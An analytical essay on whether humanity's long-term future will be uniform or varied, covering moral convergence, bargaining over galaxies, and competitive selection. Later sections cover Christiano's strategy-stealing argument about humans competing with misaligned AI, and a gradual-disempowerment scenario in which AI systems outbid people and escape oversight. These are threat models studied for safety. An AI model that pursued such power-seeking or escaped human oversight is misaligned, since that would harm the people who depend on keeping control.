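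People agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that all three are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only satisfied preferences will both want to cure diseases. With much better technology, the first might design minds that feel undifferentiated bliss and have hardly any preferences, and the second would think most of the value had been lost.

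Some present agreement also comes from pressure to conform. In 1890, after years of pressure from the American government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Such pressure could also unify future values, but only if some party were strong enough to apply it.

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to walking. People who set off from the same spot and walk 10 metres in any direction are still close together, but after 100 miles they may be very far apart. In Forethought's mathematical version, views wander at random and the average distance between two of them grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection would leave people ten times as far apart. The model assumes that nothing pulls views together, which people who expect convergence would deny.

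Over the past few centuries, many countries have moved in the same direction on slavery, democracy and the status of women, but such a pull isn't the only possible explanation. Modern values might be less individualistic if China had industrialised first. Liberal values may have spread because they helped industrial economies grow, in which case the trend could end once human labour has no economic value. Oppressed groups also won many of these changes by campaigning for themselves. Chickens can't do that, and digital minds might never do it if their designers made them content to serve.

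The rest of Moorhouse and MacAskill's case depends on what morality is. According to moral realism, there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. If that is true, Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the correct view to strike most people as strange or even alien. Some realists hold that believing a moral claim always gives you some motivation to act on it. People might then avoid learning the truth, as they avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity. Other realists think you can sincerely believe that you ought to do something and have no motivation to do it, so everyone could agree about morality without changing how they act.

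Anti-realists deny that there are any such facts. On the simplest version that Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss, one outcome is better than another if you prefer it, and people prefer different things. On a more sophisticated version, one outcome is better if you would prefer it after ideal reflection. But if there is no objectively correct way to reflect, people will choose different ways. They may differ in how far they trust their intuitions, or in how far they would move from what they care about now. Even classical utilitarians could disagree about which experiences are best.

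Some readers replied that after reflection they would want other people to get what those people want. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to a six-year-old's confidence that he and a classmate will be best friends forever, since both people may change beyond recognition. Even if the readers are right, this kind of agreement favours a mixed world, because everyone would also want everyone else's aims to succeed.

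### The strongest case for convergence

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if people do converge, the cause will probably be something about the world itself, because shared human nature is too vague to pick out one best future from so many. They therefore think it more likely that humans, aliens and AIs would all tend to converge, or that hardly anyone would, than that humans would converge only with each other.

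Experience might draw different minds toward the same values. It is hard to imagine being in intense pain without thinking that you are. Meta-ethical hedonism holds that goodness is likewise a property of experiences, that we are directly aware of it, and that this awareness inclines us to believe the experience is good. If so, any mind that could have the best experiences would tend to value them, whatever it wanted beforehand. Superintelligent advisers could also reduce moral disagreement by clearing up factual disputes and obvious errors in reasoning, which may account for much of it today.

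This would count against the third premise, because it would lead rival powers to the same value, pleasure. Moorhouse and MacAskill see some merit in meta-ethical hedonism but don't think anyone should be confident in it. They add that the best experiences might be impossible for a human to have while remaining human, so people who looked after their own interests wouldn't produce them. Advice may not help much either, because an argument that would persuade someone after a million years of thought may fail completely today, just as an argument for online privacy would have failed to persuade a Sumerian priest.

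In the 2026 *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, one participant claims that neither humans nor language models have yet discovered a general concept of goodness, and that our moral intuitions and theories both fail badly outside familiar situations. If this is right, we can predict little about what people would do with galaxies from their agreement about familiar cases. The claim leaves open whether a more capable mind could find such a concept.

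A reader in the Effective Altruism Forum's *Better Futures Discussion Thread* objected to aiming for a best future. The essays under discussion compare humanity to a ship trying to reach an island, but the reader thinks society is more like a ship drifting through uncharted waters, and should look for better regions nearby. If every powerful actor did this, the galaxies might end up being used in many ways because nobody was searching for the single best use. But a small group that wanted to optimise could still claim everything the others had no plans for.

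### Who wants the galaxies?

This happens in Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, where a majority with common-sense values keeps the Milky Way and the total utilitarians get every other galaxy within reach. Ord estimates the number of galaxies we could ever affect at about 20 billion, which he rounds up from 17.5 billion because the count is so uncertain. If spacecraft could reach all of them, the majority would have one galaxy and the utilitarians would have 99.999999995 per cent of the total.

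Real spacecraft would be slower than light. The distance they can reach is proportional to their speed, so the volume they can reach is proportional to the cube of their speed.

| Top speed | Galaxies within reach | Majority's share |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of light | 20 billion | 0.000000005% |
| 10% of the speed of light | 20 million | 0.000005% |
| 2% of the speed of light | 160,000 | 0.0006% |

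The majority's share could be up to eight times larger if we counted stars rather than galaxies, because the Milky Way may have more stars than the average galaxy. The share would become large only if spacecraft couldn't reach about 0.2 per cent of the speed of light, the speed needed to leave the Milky Way. At any of the speeds in the table, the world is almost uniform when we count galaxies, although it is mixed when we count parties.

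The utilitarians lose very little by leaving the Milky Way to the majority. According to Ord, the expansion of space puts about three more galaxies out of reach every year, so they would lose as much from a four-month delay as from giving up the Milky Way. One galaxy is also enough for the majority. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* describes a common-sense utopia as a hundred billion happy and free people living on Earth or beyond, and the Milky Way has at least one star for each of them.

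The majority might still object to what happens in the other galaxies. In the discussion thread, Moorhouse describes someone who wants their own "neck of the woods" to be as they like it and the rest of the universe to be free of anything morally repugnant. If common-sense voters found billions of galaxies of identical blissful machines repugnant, the utilitarians would have to offer them something in return or build something less efficient. Some environmentalists might want most of the cosmos left as a nature reserve, so one galaxy would not satisfy them.

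### When several parties want everything

The example also assumes that only the utilitarians have linear values, so nobody else wants billions of galaxies. Suppose instead that ten groups with different linear values have equal power and divide the resources evenly. Each group gets a tenth, and the result is the mixed world that the third premise predicts. A group that sees no value in how the other nine use their shares will consider this world only a tenth as good as it could have been.

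An even split is not guaranteed, since linear parties would accept a lottery in which the winner takes everything. When a reader argued that the future could go in a very broad range of ways, Moorhouse replied that not knowing who will win an election doesn't mean everyone will win and share power. Likewise, uncertainty about which of ten groups will prevail is not evidence that all ten will get something.

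It is hard to say how many groups like this there would be. Few people today have values on a cosmic scale, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruists. But people may acquire linear preferences through reflection, or because great wealth has already satisfied their other wants. Moorhouse and MacAskill's rough guess is that if 1 in N people have altruistic preferences at the time of the bargain, altruists will make up about 10 in N of those with roughly linear preferences of any kind.

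Suppose one person in 1,000 is an altruist and altruists make up 1 per cent of the people with linear preferences. If all altruists have linear preferences, this guess implies that about a tenth of the population does. If everyone has equal power and the other nine tenths are content with very little, the altruists could expect about 1 per cent of the galaxies, ten times their share of the population but far from a majority. Whether the other 99 per cent would be uniform depends on how many of the non-altruists with linear preferences want the same thing. If each wanted copies of himself, there would be an enormous number of separate monocultures.

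No data support the guess, but it shows how much the Milky Way example depends on the utilitarians having no competitors. If only 1 per cent of people want more than a galaxy and they all want hedonium, they may get nearly everything, but if 10 per cent want more and few of them agree, no one group gets nearly everything.

### Hybrid goods

Groups with linear values can sometimes do better than splitting the resources. If one group cares only about bliss and another cares mainly about wisdom, they could fill the galaxies with beings that are both blissful and wise. Such beings would be a hybrid good, a use of resources that two value systems both rate highly.

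Suppose each side controls half of the resources, and a hybrid being, both blissful and wise, gives each side 90 per cent as much value per unit of resource as its own favourite design. If they split the resources and each builds its favourite, each gets 50 per cent of the value it would get from controlling everything. If they put everything into the hybrid, each gets 90 per cent. Both should therefore choose the hybrid, and the galaxies would then contain copies of a single design, no more varied than a hedonist's world even though two values shaped it.

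Two equal parties would both prefer a hybrid to splitting the resources only if it gave each side more than half as much value per unit of resources as its favourite. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that such a hybrid will often exist for linear views. They think that value per unit of resources is probably concentrated in a few designs, with the vast majority of possible experiences less than half as efficient as the best. If each side's ideal is very specific, a design that combines features of both is likely to be far from either, and each side would do better by using its own half of the resources for its favourite.

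Similar values can make deals harder. In one example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but have different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment. Annie and Bob have little to offer each other because nothing counts as worshipping both gods. Either of them could probably make a better deal with Claudia.

### A good that everyone values a little

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes another way for people with linear values to gain from trade. In its example, a million people with equal resources each most want simulations of themselves. They also value "consensium", but only a thousandth as much per unit. Without an agreement, each would spend everything on their own simulations. If they all agree to spend everything on consensium instead, there is a million times as much of it as one person could have produced alone. Each person is then a thousand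 times better off by their own standards, and the entire world consists of consensium.

With n equally powerful parties, the agreement benefits everyone if each values a unit of the common good at more than 1/n of a unit of their favourite. This threshold is a half for two parties, a tenth for ten and a millionth for a million. A single good can therefore win everyone's support more easily when power is divided among more parties. The ten linear groups would produce a mixed world only if they had no common good that passed the threshold of a tenth.

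This is the most direct challenge to the third premise, because divided power and successful compromise themselves make the world uniform. It works only if there is a good that all the parties value at least slightly, because a group that hated it would refuse. Power must also be fairly equal, because a party that controlled half of the resources would join only if it valued consensium more than half as much as its own favourite.

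The agreement would also be hard to enforce, because consensium is a public good and everyone benefits from it whether or not they contribute. Each of the million people would do best if the others kept the agreement while he went back to simulating himself, so the deal would need contracts that nobody could break. Consensium also doesn't have to be one simple thing. If everyone valued a diverse civilisation, they could all support the same project and still get a mixed world.

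### How the decision is made

The same people with the same values could produce very different worlds under different rules. Most rich countries ban MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which Moorhouse and MacAskill think arguably do little harm to society and matter a great deal to a minority. A future majority that saw no point in hedonium could likewise ban it in every galaxy and lose nothing it cared about. In the Milky Way example, such a ban would prevent the nearly uniform outcome.

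Majority rule can also make the world less mixed. If 51 per cent of voters wanted hedonium and the winners could decide how to use everything, the other 49 per cent might get nothing. With ten equal groups, any six could outvote the other four and divide the four's share among themselves, which would leave the world still mixed but less varied.

The outcome also depends on whether a vote is meant to give people what they want or to find out what is right. Suppose 60 of 100 voters favour pleasure and 40 favour knowledge. If the aim is to satisfy people, splitting resources 60–40 seems reasonable. If the aim is to find the right answer, the votes are evidence. Suppose the two answers seemed equally likely beforehand, and each voter independently has a 55 per cent chance of being right. The odds in favour of pleasure are then (0.55/0.45)^20, or about 55 to one. A society that used these odds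 to maximise expected value would devote everything to pleasure, even though 40 per cent of its members disagreed.

Property rules have similar effects. Forethought notes that if whoever arrives first can claim a star system, a few very determined groups might own nearly everything. If galaxies were instead divided equally among the eight billion people alive, each person would get about 2.5. If the owners couldn't trade, the world would probably be very mixed, with many galaxies unused. If they could, people with no use for distant galaxies might sell them cheaply to people who wanted as many as possible.

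### Before or after people are rich

The result of a bargain can also depend on its timing. Suppose ordinary citizens value a comfortable life at 100 points and each 1 per cent of the galaxies at 1 point. Utilitarians value only the galaxies, also at 1 point per 1 per cent. Comfort uses almost none of the resources. If the citizens are still poor and would stay poor without a deal, a settlement that gives them comfort and s per cent of the galaxies is worth 100 + s to them and 100 − s to the utilitarians. Under the Nash bargaining rule, s is chosen to maximise (100 + s) × (100 − s). This product is largest when s is zero, so the citizens get comfortable lives and the utilitarians get all the galaxies.

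If the citizens are already comfortable when they bargain, they gain only their share of the galaxies, s, from a settlement. The rule then maximises s × (100 − s), so each side gets half of the galaxies. Unlike the earlier bargain, this one produces a mixed world, even though neither side's values have changed. The difference depends on the citizens needing the earlier deal to escape poverty. If they expected to become rich anyway, they could hold out for half from the start.

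Waiting can also make a mixed world less likely. In Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), Moorhouse points out that some deals are possible only while the outcome is uncertain, just as you can insure a house against lightning only before it strikes. Two groups with diminishing returns from resources and an even chance of gaining control of everything should agree in advance to share. Once one has won, it has no reason to offer the other anything. Two groups with linear values would gain nothing from such a deal at any stage.

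People also don't yet know what they would value after long reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people might therefore agree now to a common procedure for reflection, but refuse it once they knew where their own reflection led. If the powerful parties bound themselves to such a procedure early enough, they could end up with a single set of values they would never have reached separately.

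## Could competition itself push everyone toward one outcome?

A group that wins a share of the galaxies in a bargain still has to keep it. Any resources it spends on happiness, art or worship are unavailable for growth and defence, so if nothing restrains its rivals, a rival that only grows may end up with nearly everything. Competition would then act like an optimiser, filling the available space with whatever spreads fastest, even if nobody values spreading for its own sake.

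### How a small difference in growth adds up

If two groups start with equal resources and one grows 1 per cent faster a year, after t years it will have 1.01^t times as many resources as the other.

| Years | Faster group's size, relative to the slower | Slower group's share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 times | 27% |
| 500 | 145 times | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | About 21,000 times | 0.005% |

The difference could be as ordinary as one group spending 1 per cent of its wealth each year on living well while the other reinvests everything. An advantage of 0.1 per cent a year has the same effect but takes ten times as long.

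The slower group still becomes richer. If it grows by 2 per cent a year, it is about 20,000 times richer after 500 years, although it has less than 1 per cent of total wealth. Its small share is a problem if the two groups compete for something in fixed supply, such as stars, or if the larger group can conquer it.

Growth in space also can't stay exponential, because nothing travels faster than light and the volume a group can reach grows only with the cube of time. If two groups expand in opposite directions, a 1 per cent advantage in speed gives the faster one only 3 per cent more volume, however long they continue.

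### Minds that have no time for anything else

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom describes two ways selection could eliminate what we care about while technology keeps improving. He assumes that minds can run on computers and copy themselves, so their numbers grow quickly and selection acts fast. He also assumes that nobody controls who reproduces, and that the activities we value use resources without helping anyone compete.

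In one scenario, the successful minds do nothing but work. People spend a lot of time on humour, music, games and conversation, perhaps partly because these activities once showed mates and allies that a person was clever or healthy. Digital minds might be able to prove their abilities more easily, for example by letting others inspect them directly. Minds that still played and joked would then spend time on this without gaining any competitive benefit.

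In the other scenario, minds hand over more and more of their mental tasks to specialised programs because the programs are more efficient. Eventually no conscious mind may be left, and a very advanced economy would carry on with nobody to enjoy it.

Bostrom presents these as possibilities rather than predictions. If valued activities are a competitive handicap, he thinks the only remedy is for a singleton to change the incentives, for example by taxing minds that do nothing but reproduce and subsidising those that lead worthwhile lives.

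### Colonists at the frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) applied the same idea to space. In his model, small craft called seeds land at stars, build up resources and launch more seeds. He assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, that each colony makes its own decisions, and that whoever reaches an unclaimed star first keeps it. He also assumes that the process has gone on long enough for selection to determine how colonists at the frontier behave.

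Suppose each frontier colony produces, on average, two new colonies. Some colonists could launch their seeds a little earlier or send them a little further, so that only one and a half succeed on average. These colonists still increase in number, and they pull ahead, so their descendants become the new frontier. This continues until each colony produces, on average, only one successful new colony. The frontier then moves at the highest speed that still allows this average, so if a colony launches a million seeds, on average all but one fail.

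A colony that stops to build a pleasant society falls behind, and other colonists take the stars ahead of it. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Collecting all of a star's light, for example, might take too long to be worthwhile for a colonist. Every frontier colonist has the same priority, but this isn't quite single-value optimisation because most of the resources may go unused.

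Slower waves of colonists with different preferences might use what is left. Hanson acknowledges that such waves could follow, and says neglecting them is perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis. A wave from the same starting point at half the speed would reach an eighth of the volume in the same time. But if those left behind keep the frontier's preferences, they will leave as soon as they can to catch up.

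The result also depends on colonists spreading in short hops over many generations, which gives selection time to work. *Space races*, a paper on how fast a civilisation would settle the universe, contrasts this with long-range colonisation, which takes few generations and limited resources. If one launch site sends identical probes directly to distant galaxies, selection has little variation to act on.

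### Expand first, spend later

In response to the wildfire scenario, Carl Shulman argues that his Eudaimonians could race the Locusts for the galaxies first and build their happy societies afterwards. Their probes would have to carry instructions for building them, but a probe already needs a large store of technical and astronomical information. Shulman suggests that the extra data might slow it by one part in a trillion.

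The slower group can reach a large share of space first only if its speed penalty is tiny. Suppose two groups start at the same time, 10 light years apart, and one is slower by a small fraction p. The slower group arrives first only within a ball of radius about 5/p light years, while the farthest anyone can reach is 16.5 billion light years away, measured in today's distances.

| Speed penalty | Radius of the slower group's ball | Its share of the reachable universe |
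|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 500 light years | Practically none |
| 1 in a billion | 5 billion light years | About 3% |
| 1 in a trillion | 5 trillion light years | Almost half |

So Shulman's argument works for probes that carry a few extra instructions, but not for ships that carry a pleasant society. Leaving earlier can make up for some of the difference. A penalty of one in a billion adds about 17 years over the whole distance, so a group that left 17 years earlier would lose nothing.

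Hanson accepted that this could work for colonists with enough foresight and self-control. Shulman thought self-control would be easier to program into a probe than to find in a human. The colonists would also need stable goals and territory they could defend.

The Eudaimonians would still lose half the galaxies to the Locusts, and both groups would burn resources in the race. Shulman expects this waste to fall as the universe fills up, because there is no reason to destroy the last few star systems for extra speed when there is nowhere left to colonise.

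### Can any set of values copy the winner?

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) considers a more general version of this reply, in which humans compete with AI systems that don't share human values. If the AI systems have a strategy for gaining influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size could use an analogous strategy to gain a similar amount. This influence is flexible, meaning that it consists of resources and power that the holder can later use for any purpose. If humans start with 99 per cent of the resources, they might therefore hope to end up with about 99 per cent of the influence.

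The name comes from a proof about games like noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any move and then follow that strategy herself. Both players would win, which is impossible.

If the assumption holds, competition favours patient groups, whether they want hedonium, paperclips or art. Suppose two groups start equal and both reinvest everything, except that one first spends half its resources on itself. That group's share falls from a half to a third and stays there. But a group that keeps spending 1 per cent a year has almost nothing after a thousand years. Competition would therefore remove groups that never stop consuming and leave the patient ones in roughly their original proportions. If those groups wanted different things, the result would still be mixed.

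Competition could push everyone toward one outcome if some goals are easier to pursue than others. It may be easier to build an AI that makes money than one that does what its owner would want after careful thought, because profit is easier to measure. Simple goals may also make it easier for allies to agree on a plan. People who want to decide later how to use their resources need food and clean air to survive until then, while a machine with a fixed goal needs neither. Others may also persuade these people to change their minds in the meantime.

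Copying can also be a bad idea when both sides could lose. Suppose two equally strong groups can each launch an attack that has a 60 per cent chance of winning the attacker everything and a 40 per cent chance of destroying everything. The reckless group values its own victory at 100 and anything else at zero. The cautious group values its own victory at 100, its rival's at 70 and destruction at zero. Attacking is worth 60 to the reckless group, so it prefers that to an even chance of winning peacefully, which is worth 50. The cautious group can expect 60 if it attacks first and 0.6 × 70 = 42 if it waits for its rival to attack. Surrendering is worth 70, so it surrenders, and the reckless group wins without a fight.

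Wei Dai, commenting on the post, doubted that people could copy a strategy too complex for them to understand, and argued that an AI that deferred to their mistakes would do worse than one that pursued its own goal without interference. Christiano answered that people wouldn't need to choose the strategy, because they could tell their AI to gather flexible influence and keep them in control of it. This answer depends on people being able to build an AI that reliably does so. Christiano had set that difficulty aside by assuming that humans could use the same methods as their rivals.

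### Limits that rivals could set together

Rivals could also agree to compete less fiercely. According to Hanson (2008), whether our descendants strip their surroundings or develop them sustainably depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Even Bostrom's remedy, a singleton, doesn't require a ruler, because his definition can include a universal moral code.

Countries have made some agreements of this kind. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer and restricted trade in them with non-members, which discouraged countries from staying out. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships, lasted only until Japan withdrew in the 1930s.

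An agreement to grow more slowly could fail even if nearly everyone kept it. If a group with one thousandth of the resources stayed out and grew 1 percentage point a year faster than the members, it would be as large as all of them combined in about 700 years. But if the members noticed within 50 years, the outsider would still have less than 0.2 per cent of the total, and they could stop it or return to full speed. An agreement that binds members only while others also hold back might therefore work well on Earth, but between galaxies the news that someone was growing faster would arrive far too late.

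Hanson's colonists race partly because nobody owns a star until they reach it. If they divided up the stars before launching anything, and could enforce the division, arriving first would bring them nothing. Hanson doubts that anyone could enforce such claims against seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Competition could cause people to lose control of the future long before anyone colonises space. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that this could happen without any AI plotting to take control. They think economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well largely because these systems depend on people. In the United States, for example, wages have made up about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent.

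If AI did most jobs better and more cheaply, firms that kept people in charge would lose business to firms that didn't. AI systems can work without rest and copy themselves, and they aren't subject to the payroll taxes and safety rules that apply to human workers. Once people expected machines to take over an occupation, they would have less reason to train for it, which would speed up the change. A government could try to protect workers, but companies that gained from automation could use their profits to influence government and public opinion.

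People might remain comfortable. If human incomes doubled while the economy grew a hundredfold, people would be richer, but their share of total income would fall from 100 to 2 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could lead to human extinction, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it. Making each AI system do what its designers want would not be enough.

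One objection is that machines can replace workers without replacing owners. Profits would still go to shareholders, who could let their companies compete as hard as possible and spend the money on whatever they liked. This is Christiano's argument applied to firms. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI labour might be too fast and complex for people to oversee, and that some AI systems might in effect own themselves. Even if owners kept control, people who owned nothing would lose most of their bargaining power, and wealth could become concentrated enough to help somebody become dominant.

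*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. Mass unemployment or political unrest might well interrupt it, although a country that slowed down would still worry about others that hadn't. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) takes the scenario more or less as given and classes it as an unintentional risk involving many agents. It concludes that, because there is no single culprit to stop, much of the work would be managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met.

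None of this implies that the economy would end up with one goal. Kulveit and colleagues imagine nearly all activity serving AI operations irrelevant to people, but different AI systems could still pursue different goals.

### Is competition as dangerous as dominance?

Competition seems a smaller threat to variety in how distant galaxies are used than a single dominant actor. A dominant actor who wanted hedonium would need to launch the probes only once. Competition would produce a uniform universe only if selection had many generations to work, patient groups couldn't keep up or defend what they had claimed, and no agreement held. Several patient groups with different aims could survive even very harsh competition.

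For people on Earth, the two threats are closer in size. Most people are not patient in the required sense, because they want to spend much of what they have during their own lives. Competition could leave them with little influence even if the future remained varied, and this might happen simply because firms and governments kept behaving as they do now.

Reducing the risk that competition produces a single-value world can increase the risk that a ruler produces one, and vice versa. An authority that could inspect every launch and tax every fast-growing group would be a tempting target for a coup. If it cut the first risk from 10 per cent to 2 per cent but raised the second by more than 8 percentage points, a single-value world would become more likely overall. Spreading advanced technology widely makes it harder for anyone to dominate, but it also increases the number of parties that would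 have to agree to slow down. Dividing territory before expansion begins could reduce both risks if each group could defend its own part without help from a central authority.
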